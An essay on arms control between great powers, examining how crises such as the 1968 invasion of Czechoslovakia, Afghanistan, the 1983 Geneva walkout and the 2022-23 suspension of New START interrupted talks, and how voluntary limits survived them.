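# How great-power crises interrupt technology arms control, and what survives them

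## What arms control between great powers is made of

Larsen and Wirtz's textbook *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) defines arms control broadly, as any agreement among states to regulate some part of their military capability. An agreement can concern the number of weapons, their type, their location or how ready they are to fire. It can be informal, and it does not have to require reductions. Disarmament is narrower because it aims to reduce or eliminate weapons.

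Most arms control among great powers has concerned nuclear weapons and involved the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 first pushed both leaderships towards it, according to the American Foreign Service Association's short history *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Since then, wars and crises have repeatedly interrupted the talks, often over matters that had little to do with the weapons under discussion. An interruption rarely stops everything, because an arms-control relationship has several parts (ceilings on weapons, inspections, emergency lines between capitals and so on), and a government can shut down one and keep another.

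### The treaties

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, took two and a half years. It ended on 26 May 1972, when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, but the United States never ratified it.

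The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. New START, in force from February 2011, capped American and Russian strategic weapons, those that can reach the other side's homeland.

None of these agreements is still binding, and they ended in different ways. A state can withdraw from a treaty, as the United States did from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. It can suspend a treaty, which means it stops carrying out the terms without leaving, as Russia did with New START in February 2023. The parties can also let a treaty lapse at the end of its term, as happened with New START on 5 February 2026. SALT II never entered into force, but both governments kept to its main ceilings for years. Keeping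 to a limit that is not, or is no longer, legally binding is called voluntary observance.

No successor is in sight. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the promise came with no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

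### Why rivals accept limits at all

For most of the 1950s, few people in Washington expected a serious agreement with Moscow. The prevailing view was that weapons were a symptom of political conflict, so an agreement about them could only come after the conflict had eased. Morton Halperin, who had worked in that world, writes in *Arms Control* (1983) that American governments made proposals to look good, and that each proposal contained a "joker", usually a demand for inspections so intrusive that the Soviet leaders were bound to refuse.

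In the early 1960s, the two governments were still pretending that general disarmament depended on whether each side should keep 2.1 million or 2.5 million troops. The Pentagon asked Halperin whether the United States could accept 2.3 million. He looked for the study behind the American figure of 2.5 million and found that nobody had written one.

Halperin belonged to a small group of civilian strategists who thought an agreement might be worth having. He and the economist Thomas Schelling set out the case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). By arms control they meant any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. They argued that Americans and Soviets had a common interest in military matters, where most people saw only conflict, and not just in other areas, perhaps trade, where people already accepted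 that they might have one.

The main argument concerns surprise attack. Suppose each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground. Firing first would then bring a large advantage, and in a crisis each government would have a reason to fire simply because it suspected the other was about to. Either might start a war that neither wants. If the missiles on both sides can survive a first strike, that reason to hurry disappears. Strategists call this crisis stability. It means that a government may gain when its enemy's forces become safer, and that some increases in weapons are good arms control. Schelling's "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization" (1960) presents the point as military advice, arguing that cooperation with potential enemies can improve one's own military position.

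The political scientist Robert Jervis identified a weakness in this argument in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Fear of surprise attack can cause war, but so can failure to deter an aggressor, and it may be better to keep an aggressor's forces vulnerable. Jervis also thought that the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years owed more to change inside the Soviet Union than to clever ideas or new technology. If he is right, the 1950s view that agreements follow politics was partly correct.

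Governments also use arms control to seek advantage over each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* distinguishes agreements that seek disarmament, stability or advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the ABM Treaty. So a signature does not prove that the signatories shared Schelling's reasoning. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War, which is hard to square with the idea that political conflict has to end before arms control can begin.

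### The working parts

A numerical limit consists of a ceiling and a rule for counting. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this was because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would find nothing to count. The ceiling of 1,550 was therefore partly a convention, and it worked because both governments used the same one.

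Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping the limits. The least intrusive method relies on national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and sensors a state can operate without the other side's help. SALT I used only these. The Interim Agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, barred each party from interfering with the other's means of observation or deliberately hiding things from them.

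On-site inspection goes further by letting inspectors from one side visit the other's facilities under agreed rules. New START allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The hosts kept each warhead covered, so the inspectors learned little beyond the number.

Parties to a treaty also need a way to handle disputes. A consultative commission is a standing body, set up by a treaty, where the parties raise questions about compliance. SALT I had the Standing Consultative Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva. The New START commission's work was mostly routine. At a session in February 2014, the delegations agreed on how many missile launches they would exchange flight data on that year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary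 *New START Treaty*.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 that lets their leaders reach each other in an emergency. Notifications, by contrast, are routine, agreed messages that report a launch, movement, exercise or accident. Under New START, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, and again when it arrived, so that American satellites could follow it.

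Negotiations, the part of arms control that makes the news, are one kind of official dialogue, or Track 1, in which officials speak for their governments. Governments also hold strategic stability dialogues, in which officials discuss how to avoid nuclear war and arms racing without drafting a treaty. These dialogues commit governments to little, so they are easy to start and easy to call off.

Expert contacts take place alongside the official talks. In unofficial, or Track II, dialogues, experts from two countries meet without speaking for their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues also include officials. The best-known example of expert contacts is the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists began meeting in 1957. Such contacts can matter a good deal. *The emergence of cooperation (2009)* credits a community of American experts with a key role in creating the shared American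 and Soviet understanding on which nuclear arms control rested.

The last component is international bodies, which belong to many states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, has a permanent staff and a budget. Other arrangements have much less structure. One is the P5 process, in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have met since 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

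### Why agreements are rare

Governments seldom agree to limit arms, even when limits could benefit both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a government can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspectors who check that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack the base.

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a bargaining model in which one state may arm in secret while the other watches. In slightly simplified notation, a deal without inspections can hold only if

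δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. In any period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the cheater than the punishment it would otherwise suffer. The left-hand side is what the cheater risks. S is the value the deal saves the two states together, τ is the probability that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight both states put on the next period.

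As an invented example, let δ be close to 1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the watcher needs to catch about one failed attempt in three. If the chance is 20 per cent, the watcher needs to catch almost nine in ten. A state therefore has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can arm faster.

Where satellites and spies cannot watch closely enough to verify compliance, inspections have to make up the difference. But inspections must not reveal so much military information that the inspecting state would rather exploit it than keep the deal. If verifying compliance requires revealing more than that, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one.

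Historical cases suggest that great powers can limit weapons when they can check compliance without revealing too much about their own forces. Between the world wars they limited battleships, which take years to build in plain view, but reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown its allies how empty its arsenals were. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved enough to verify compliance.

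The INF missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone were not enough to verify compliance. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but the US government then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. The treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

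The evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, where fewer internal records are available. The model explains which deals are possible, but not why talks stop on a particular day. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, did not affect how well satellites could see missile silos. Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of whether adversaries want to negotiate at all comes before the question of how to make an agreement enforceable.

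The model does suggest that a crisis should disrupt on-site inspections most. When war looks closer, military secrets become more valuable and visits by foreign inspectors more dangerous, while satellite monitoring continues as before. The model gives no similar reason for a consultative commission to stop meeting, because its delegates in Geneva don't see missile bases.

### The crises, and the question they raise

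Eight crises supply most of the evidence. Five of them set Washington against Moscow and three set it against Beijing.

| Year | Crisis | Talks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia | Opening of SALT |
| 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | US ratification of SALT II |
| 1983 | Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner; arrival of new US missiles in Western Europe | INF and strategic arms talks in Geneva |
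| 1999 | NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | US–China talks on arms control, non-proliferation and human rights; military contacts |
| 2001 | Collision of a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan | US–China military contacts |
| 2014 | Russian annexation of Crimea | US–Russian military contacts and talks on missile defence |
| 2022 | Russian invasion of Ukraine | US–Russian strategic stability dialogue; New START inspections and commission |
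| 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | US–China consultations on arms control and non-proliferation |

The table mostly covers talks, and the other parts of arms control did not always stop or continue with them. New START shows how much their outcomes can differ. Russia blocked inspections and commission meetings from 2022, and from February 2023 it also withheld the data and notifications that the treaty required, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Throughout, it kept saying it would respect the treaty's central limits.

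When talks stop, it is harder to judge whether the surviving parts of arms control matter later than to identify which parts keep working. On the old view of the 1950s, survival makes no difference, because agreements return when relations improve. On the opposite view, surviving parts speed that return, since officials who still have the data, the commission and their contacts have less to rebuild. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and damages its own security by doing so (NIPP 2026). If that is right, the survival of these parts does matter, but it does harm.

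Counting cases will not settle whether the parts of arms control that survive a crisis help talks restart. There are only eight cases, and governments probably keep more running when a quarrel is mild, so a quick restart after a mild quarrel is weak evidence that the surviving parts helped. Better evidence would be whether the officials who resumed talks in each case used what had survived the pause.

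## How a crisis stops the talks

A crisis stops arms-control talks only when a government decides to stop them. The government can postpone talks that have not opened, withhold ratification of a treaty it has signed, walk out of a negotiation, or suspend an existing dialogue or treaty. It usually has several reasons, some of which predate the crisis.

### Postponement: Czechoslovakia, 1968

President Lyndon Johnson wanted talks on strategic missiles well before Moscow did. When he pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first, according to the State Department's summary of its records from those years. A year later he agreed to talk. Kosygin (1968) proposed in a message of 20 August 1968 that delegations meet in Geneva on 30 September, and suggested announcing this on 22 August. The White House was preparing a summit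 announcement for the 21st. On the evening of the 20th, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson that Warsaw Pact troops were going into Czechoslovakia.

Johnson convened the National Security Council that night. He asked whether the two governments could still talk, and whether an American presence at a summit would seem to condone the invasion, according to the State Department's *Notes of Emergency Meeting of the National Security Council*. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him the United States lacked the forces for a military response. The summit announcement was one of the few things Johnson could withhold at once, and he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk to let Dobrynin know it would not go out the next day.

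Johnson did not mean to give up the talks. The State Department's *Summary Notes of the 590th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1968) records Rusk's report to the Council in early September. He said the government had cancelled goodwill gestures such as a Minnesota band's visit to the Soviet Union, but he listed missile control among the problems that remained after the invasion. That month Johnson had officials sound out Dobrynin about a summit, and Moscow responded well. By mid-November, the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, judged the Soviet side "clearly ready to go" in his *Information Memorandum* to Johnson (1968). He thought Moscow, like Washington, wanted to keep the work on missile control moving into the next administration.

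Richard Nixon, who had just won the election, let Moscow know that he objected to a summit before he took office. His adviser Henry Kissinger told a Soviet diplomat that such a meeting would be propaganda meant to embarrass the new team. The Johnson White House gave up the idea in December. The talks opened in November 1969, almost exactly a year after Defense Secretary Clark Clifford warned that Nixon's people might need a year to get ready. The invasion explains why the talks did not start on 30 September, but most of the delay after that owes at least as much to the American election.

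### Ratification withheld: SALT II, 1980

Carter signed SALT II in June 1979 and needed 67 Senate votes to ratify it. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 2 January 1980 Carter's National Security Council decided to leave the treaty on the Senate's calendar but not seek a vote, as his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recorded in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1980). The next day Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the debate, and the White House (1980) called consideration of the treaty "inappropriate at this time".

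The Council chose to pursue talks on chemical and radiological weapons because they served American interests, let negotiations on a nuclear test ban continue slowly, and postponed a meeting on arms exports. It also cancelled sessions of the joint committees on agriculture and health, although these had nothing to do with weapons.

The administration gave two explanations for the delay. Carter's televised *Address by President Carter to the Nation* gave Soviet aggression as the reason. Five months later, in a memorandum to Brzezinski, the staff members Molander, Thomson and Ermath (1980) wrote that the administration had always attributed the delay to a lack of political support at home and had never presented it as a direct response to Soviet behaviour. This second explanation protected the official position that arms control should go ahead on its merits. Howard Baker, the Republican leader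 in the Senate, was not persuaded and said that Carter had "embraced linkage in a lavish way" (Mohr 1980, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*).

There is good evidence that the treaty was failing before the invasion. According to Mohr, informal polls of uncommitted senators had already pointed to a serious possibility of defeat. Around the start of December, Byrd told reporters that the treaty might not reach the floor before the end of the year, according to a press report in the CIA's files, *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979). Edward Rowny, a general who opposed the treaty, remembered about 55 votes in favour (*Edward L. Rowny*, Army Corps of Engineers). He was an interested party, but his account agrees with the others that the treaty was in trouble.

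Nearly all of the measured decline in American public support for the SALT II treaty came before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Among Americans who knew something about the treaty, Gallup found three supporters for every opponent in March 1979 and about five for every three in June. The two sides were level by September and still level, at 26 per cent each, in March 1980, three months after the invasion. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt 1982) collects these figures, along with polls by NBC and the Associated Press in which support fell from 72 to 43 per cent between April and September 1979. The polls don't measure how senators would have voted, and a senator who was wavering in November may well have made up his mind in January.

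Critics thought that the Senate balked at SALT II because the treaty was bad, while Brzezinski blamed Soviet conduct abroad. Platt reports both of these common explanations but blames the administration for presenting the treaty badly. For two years officials described it as slightly better than nothing and as a step towards a more serious SALT III. This drew attention to the treaty's faults and lost the support of senators such as George McGovern, who cared about arms control and thought the treaty achieved too little of it.

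Carter's decision saved the treaty from a vote it would probably have lost. Democratic leaders had urged him to ask for the delay so that Republicans could not say they had forced him to withdraw the treaty, and Ronald Reagan, then running for president, called Afghanistan a convenient way out of a defeat. Keeping the unratified treaty on the Senate calendar also left both governments free to observe its limits, which they did. But the delay created a problem for Carter in Europe. By June, his staff were noting that Moscow had begun to suggest that talks on European missiles should wait until the United States ratified SALT II.

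The treaty was already likely to fail, and the invasion probably made its defeat certain. The vote counts give no evidence that it had been about to pass.

### Walkout: Geneva, 1983

When the INF talks began in November 1981, NATO had already decided, in 1979, to station new American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless the Soviet Union agreed to reduce its SS-20 missiles. Soviet negotiators never accepted any new American missiles, and Moscow put more effort into encouraging the Western European peace movement than into bargaining, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise, but both governments rejected it. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the negotiations "ritualized time-fillers" while both sides waited to see whether Western European governments would take the missiles.

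On 26 October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, threatened to leave the talks if the United States deployed its new missiles in Western Europe. The West German parliament approved the missiles in November, and on 23 November the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, ended the talks in a 25-minute meeting. He said only that the Soviet side was discontinuing the round and could set no date for another. Time reported that the delegations exchanged presents.

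The other negotiations also stopped within weeks. The talks on strategic arms (START) held their last session on 8 December, and talks on conventional forces in Central Europe adjourned a week later, both without a date for resuming, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984). Rowny, who led the American START delegation, recalled in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, told him START would not resume until the INF problem was resolved. Moscow stopped START to increase pressure over the missiles, not because of a dispute over strategic arms.

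Once West Germany accepted the missiles, Soviet leaders had to carry out Andropov's threat to walk out or lose credibility, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, which also attributes the walkout to paralysis in the Kremlin. Andropov had by then been out of public view for more than three months. The missiles arrived anyway, and the first in Britain were operational by 1 January 1984. Washington had said in October that it would keep negotiating after deployment began, and would halt or reverse deployment if there was an agreement. Moscow therefore gave up its direct way of bargaining over the number of missiles when it left. The American diplomat Thomas Simons thought that Moscow's standing in world opinion also suffered badly, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons* (1986). President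 Reagan, meanwhile, could offer to resume the talks at once.

### Suspension: 2022 and 2023

The United States and Russia revived their strategic stability dialogue in 2021 and last held it in January 2022, when Russian troops were already massed near Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the State Department suspended the dialogue within two days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain* (2022). An American official later said Washington could consider returning if Russia showed good faith and there was a prospect of more than "just another meeting in Geneva".

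The dialogue had produced nothing that either side could lose, so the harm in suspending it came from the timing. On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences never seen in their history, as the Arms Control Association reported, and the two governments then closed the forum in which they discussed nuclear risks. Russia came to treat the pause as its own decision, and a foreign ministry official called the dialogue "frozen" until Russia completed its operation in Ukraine, according to The Business Standard's *Russia says strategic stability dialogue with US 'frozen,' TASS reports*.

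Cooperation under New START broke down more slowly. Both sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, citing visa and travel restrictions on Russians, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission that might have discussed resuming inspections, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov explained that arms control was not "immune" to events elsewhere, according to the Arms Control Association.

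On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of meddling with its nuclear facilities, according to Interfax's *Russia suspends participation in New START, not withdrawing from it*. His conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine, according to Bugos (2023), *Russia Suspends New START*. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, according to The Washington Times (2023).

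The announcement changed less than it suggested, because inspections had stopped almost three years earlier and the commission was not meeting. Little remained to suspend except data exchanges and notifications. Putin kept to the central limits, so he could demand something in return for full participation in the treaty while avoiding a race in deployed warheads. But Russia also gave up its own right to inspect American bases.

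### The argument over linkage

In 2022 Washington made the dialogue depend on Russian conduct in Ukraine, and in 2023 Moscow made the treaty depend on American conduct there. Diplomats call this linkage. Both countries also did this during the Cold War. Kosygin linked missile talks to Vietnam in 1967, when Johnson wanted missiles treated separately, and Nixon then adopted linkage as American policy. After Washington recognised China in December 1978, Moscow slowed SALT II and postponed a summit to show its displeasure. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) explains that each side assumed the other valued arms control highly and tried to use that as leverage.

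Kissinger gave the fullest defence of linkage in an excerpt from his memoirs, published as Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. He feared that arms control without linkage could become "a safety valve for Soviet expansionism". In his view, people would respond to each aggressive Soviet move by saying that the new tension made the talks more important than ever, and Moscow would never face any consequences. He was less strict in practice. By January 1976 he was unwilling to risk progress in SALT over other disputes, and The Spectator's *The limits of detente* (1976) complained that he had made it a principle to keep them separate.

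Brzezinski's case was more about American politics. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union and Cuba helped Ethiopia fight Somalia over the Ogaden region, and Brzezinski later said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden". He meant that Americans would not support a treaty with a government that behaved this way, whatever the treaty said. Enough senators reacting to the news can create this kind of linkage without a decision by the president, so it would have threatened SALT II even if Carter had refused to connect the treaty with Africa.

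The case for keeping arms control separate from other disputes starts from self-interest. If a limit on missiles makes the United States safer, withholding it to punish Moscow also harms the United States. Carter's Council reasoned this way when it continued the chemical weapons talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the same case in June 2023 when he offered to discuss nuclear risks without "waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences", according to Air Force Times, but Russia was not interested.

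The disagreement is about which government wants the talks more. Linkage can work only if the other side would rather give up the disputed conduct than lose the talks, and if the side making the threat can accept losing them. The five decisions described above did little to change the disputed conduct. Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan for years, NATO deployed its missiles, and Russia and the United States continued what each had been doing in Ukraine.

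Supporters of linkage can reply that its benefit is the acts it prevented, which nobody can count. Rostow made a similar argument in November 1968, predicting that once missile talks began, Moscow would hold back over Berlin and Eastern Europe to avoid wrecking them. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan while SALT II was before the Senate is weaker evidence against linkage than it first appears, because the treaty already seemed likely to fail and Soviet leaders had little to lose.

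### Crises that did not stop the talks

In the spring of 1972 the United States gave Moscow a strong reason to cancel its coming summit with Nixon. After North Vietnam launched a large offensive on 30 March, American bombing in April accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships. In May Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, the port through which much of North Vietnam's supplies came. He was due in Moscow later that month. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) quotes a memo in which he told Kissinger that the summit could not be the primary consideration, and that he was prepared to cancel it himself if the war went badly.

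Neither Nixon nor Kissinger was sure whether Moscow would cancel the summit. On 12 May Kissinger put the chance that it would go ahead at slightly better than even, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their telephone calls. He added that if the Soviet leaders cancelled, they would need 18 months to get back to the same position. They did not cancel, and Nixon arrived on 22 May and signed SALT I on the 26th. The Soviet reasons are partly guesswork, since this evidence consists of American predictions, but Kissinger's prediction was correct and the agreements were nearly ready to sign.

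The second case comes from the same INF talks that collapsed in November 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Time reported that the next INF session opened five days later. In a statement on 21 September, Reagan said that continuing the arms talks had been one of his first decisions (Reagan Library, 1983). He sent Nitze back to Geneva and let Secretary of State George Shultz go ahead with a planned meeting with the Soviet foreign minister in Madrid.

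Reagan's administration broke off its high-level dialogue with Moscow and reopened it only in November, according to Papers Past's *U.S., Moscow begin talking again*. Cutting that dialogue made it easier to let the arms talks continue. Shultz was also anxious not to turn the shooting into a quarrel between just the United States and the Soviet Union, because people from many countries had died.

These outcomes depended on whether the aggrieved government still had a use for the talks, not on how serious the crisis was. The INF talks survived the killing of 269 people in September, when the Reagan administration needed to be seen negotiating because Western European governments were about to accept American missiles despite large protests. Less than three months later, with the same delegations and the same weapons in dispute, the Soviet Union walked out over a deployment expected for four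 years. It had been negotiating in Geneva mainly to prevent that deployment and no longer could.

The prospect of loss also fits 1972, when Moscow had an agreement within reach, and 2022, when the Americans had only another meeting to give up. It fits 1968 badly. Johnson very much wanted the missile talks, but he postponed them because announcing them the morning after an invasion would have looked like approval. Carter could not continue quietly either, because his treaty required a public debate and 67 votes. Reagan needed neither a new announcement nor a vote to send Nitze back to an already scheduled session. Talks seem safest when the injured government has something to gain from them and can continue without asking its public for new approval, though with so few cases this is only a reasonable guess.

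### What a list of interruptions leaves out

A list of interrupted talks cannot show how often crises interrupt talks. Suppose that 20 crises occur during negotiations and five of them stop the negotiations. A historian who collects only interruptions will see five crises that all stopped talks, and may conclude that crises stop talks. The other 15 leave little trace, because a delegation that returns to Geneva as planned gets little press coverage. The talks that continued in May 1972 and September 1983 are easy to find mainly because people at the time expected them to stop.

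The Vietnam War shows how hard the missing cases are to count. From 1965 the Soviet government froze much of its business with Washington, and a list of interruptions would include that freeze. Yet during the war the two governments signed a civil aviation agreement in 1966 and the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, and finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze "controlled", meaning that Soviet leaders made exceptions for what they badly wanted. Ambassador Foy Kohler thought they wanted the space treaty because they could not afford an arms race in space.

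Talks also stall without a crisis. In 1964 the Johnson administration put off ratifying a consular agreement with Moscow because it did not want a fight with Republicans before the election. SALT II, the INF talks and New START's inspections were each in trouble before the event usually blamed. A fair comparison would have to include negotiations that failed in calm years, of which there were probably many.

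## Limits that both sides kept without a treaty in force

Carter set SALT II aside in January 1980 but kept to its limits. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed mostly within them for almost seven years, although the Senate never voted on the treaty. They had done something similar when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before SALT II was finished. Each government announced separately that it would go on respecting the old freeze.

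From 1977 until the START treaty took effect in 1994, no binding agreement limited American and Russian long-range missiles and bombers, so any limits on them were voluntary. The ABM Treaty still limited defences. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, objects to the common description of its lapse in February 2026 as the first time since 1972 that nothing capped the two countries' long-range weapons.

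### SALT II after 1980

SALT II limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,320 launchers for missiles with several separately targeted warheads and bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be on land.

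In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. As signatories, both countries already had a weaker duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until they made clear that they would not join it.

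Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, calling it "fatally flawed" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In 1982 he nevertheless promised that the United States would not "undercut" SALT I or SALT II as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The wording let him keep the limits without endorsing the treaty, and Moscow again agreed to keep them too.

At first the promise barely constrained Washington. In 1979 it had about 1,050 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, well short of the limit of 1,200. But the Navy was adding Ohio-class submarines with 24 launch tubes each, and the seventh, due at sea in late 1985, would have put the total over the limit. In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine, USS Sam Rayburn, to make room (Reagan Library (1985)). Senator Pete Wilson would have preferred to put it in dry dock, where the Navy could have recovered it, and Senator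 James McClure called dismantling it "nutty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*.

The best evidence that Moscow kept to the sublimits comes from Reagan's complaint about Soviet conduct on 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library (1986)). When Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had about 750 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, some 600 of them on land. By 1986 it was within a few launchers of the sublimits, which were 1,200 in total and 820 on land. Reagan cited this as proof that the treaty allowed a build-up, and it did, since Soviet warheads rose from about 7,000 to over 9,000 in the same years. But he did not accuse Moscow of exceeding either sublimit.

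Reagan's charges concerned other rules. Washington held that the SS-25, a mobile missile, was a second new type of land-based missile, when SALT II allowed only one. It also accused Moscow of encrypting missile test data, which made verification harder, and of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Under SALT I, American officials found one unambiguous violation, the use of facilities at old SS-7 missile sites (State Department). Moscow rejected the main charges.

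### The bomber that broke the limit

In May 1986 the eighth Ohio-class submarine, USS Nevada, was about to begin sea trials, and the United States again had to choose between staying under the SALT ceiling and carrying out its own plans. Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions about strategic forces on SALT standards. He also ordered the retirement of two more Poseidon submarines, which kept the United States under the ceilings for some months longer. He insisted that this had nothing to do with SALT, since the reactor cores were nearly exhausted and he did not think the submarines were worth refuelling.

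He also said the United States would break the treaty's terms when it converted its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles, which was expected near the end of the year. Until then, he said, Moscow still had time to change course. In July a British minister told the House of Lords that the United States was still complying and that Britain hoped both sides would continue to do so (Hansard (1986)). Interest in some sort of ceiling survived even in the White House, where the national security adviser, John Poindexter, asked Reagan to approve a study of interim limits, some of them possibly taken from SALT (Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*).

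The 131st bomber entered service in November, and the United States dismantled nothing to compensate. Reagan replaced the old ceilings with a looser promise not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union.

The SALT II limits survived the invasion of Afghanistan, the shooting-down of the Korean airliner and the Soviet walkout from the Geneva talks. They also outlasted the treaty's term, which would have ended on 31 December 1985 even if the treaty had been ratified. They ended because of a weapon that Washington wanted and a long dispute over compliance, a year after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had met in Geneva and while the two governments were negotiating deeper cuts. A crisis has few ways to interrupt a voluntary limit, because such a limit needs no session in Geneva and no vote in the Senate.

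### New START after the 2023 suspension

Washington did not recognise Putin's suspension of New START, so in the American view Russia still had a legal duty to keep to limits that Moscow called voluntary. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*, Washington also announced that it was ready to keep to the limits.

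Russian compliance with the limits is harder to judge than Soviet compliance was in the 1980s. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 launchers. With no new data and no inspections, the State Department concluded in January 2025 that it could not confirm Russian compliance during 2024. It was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought that Russia might have gone over by a small number of warheads for part of the year.

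On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty ended, the Russian Foreign Ministry was still waiting for a formal answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

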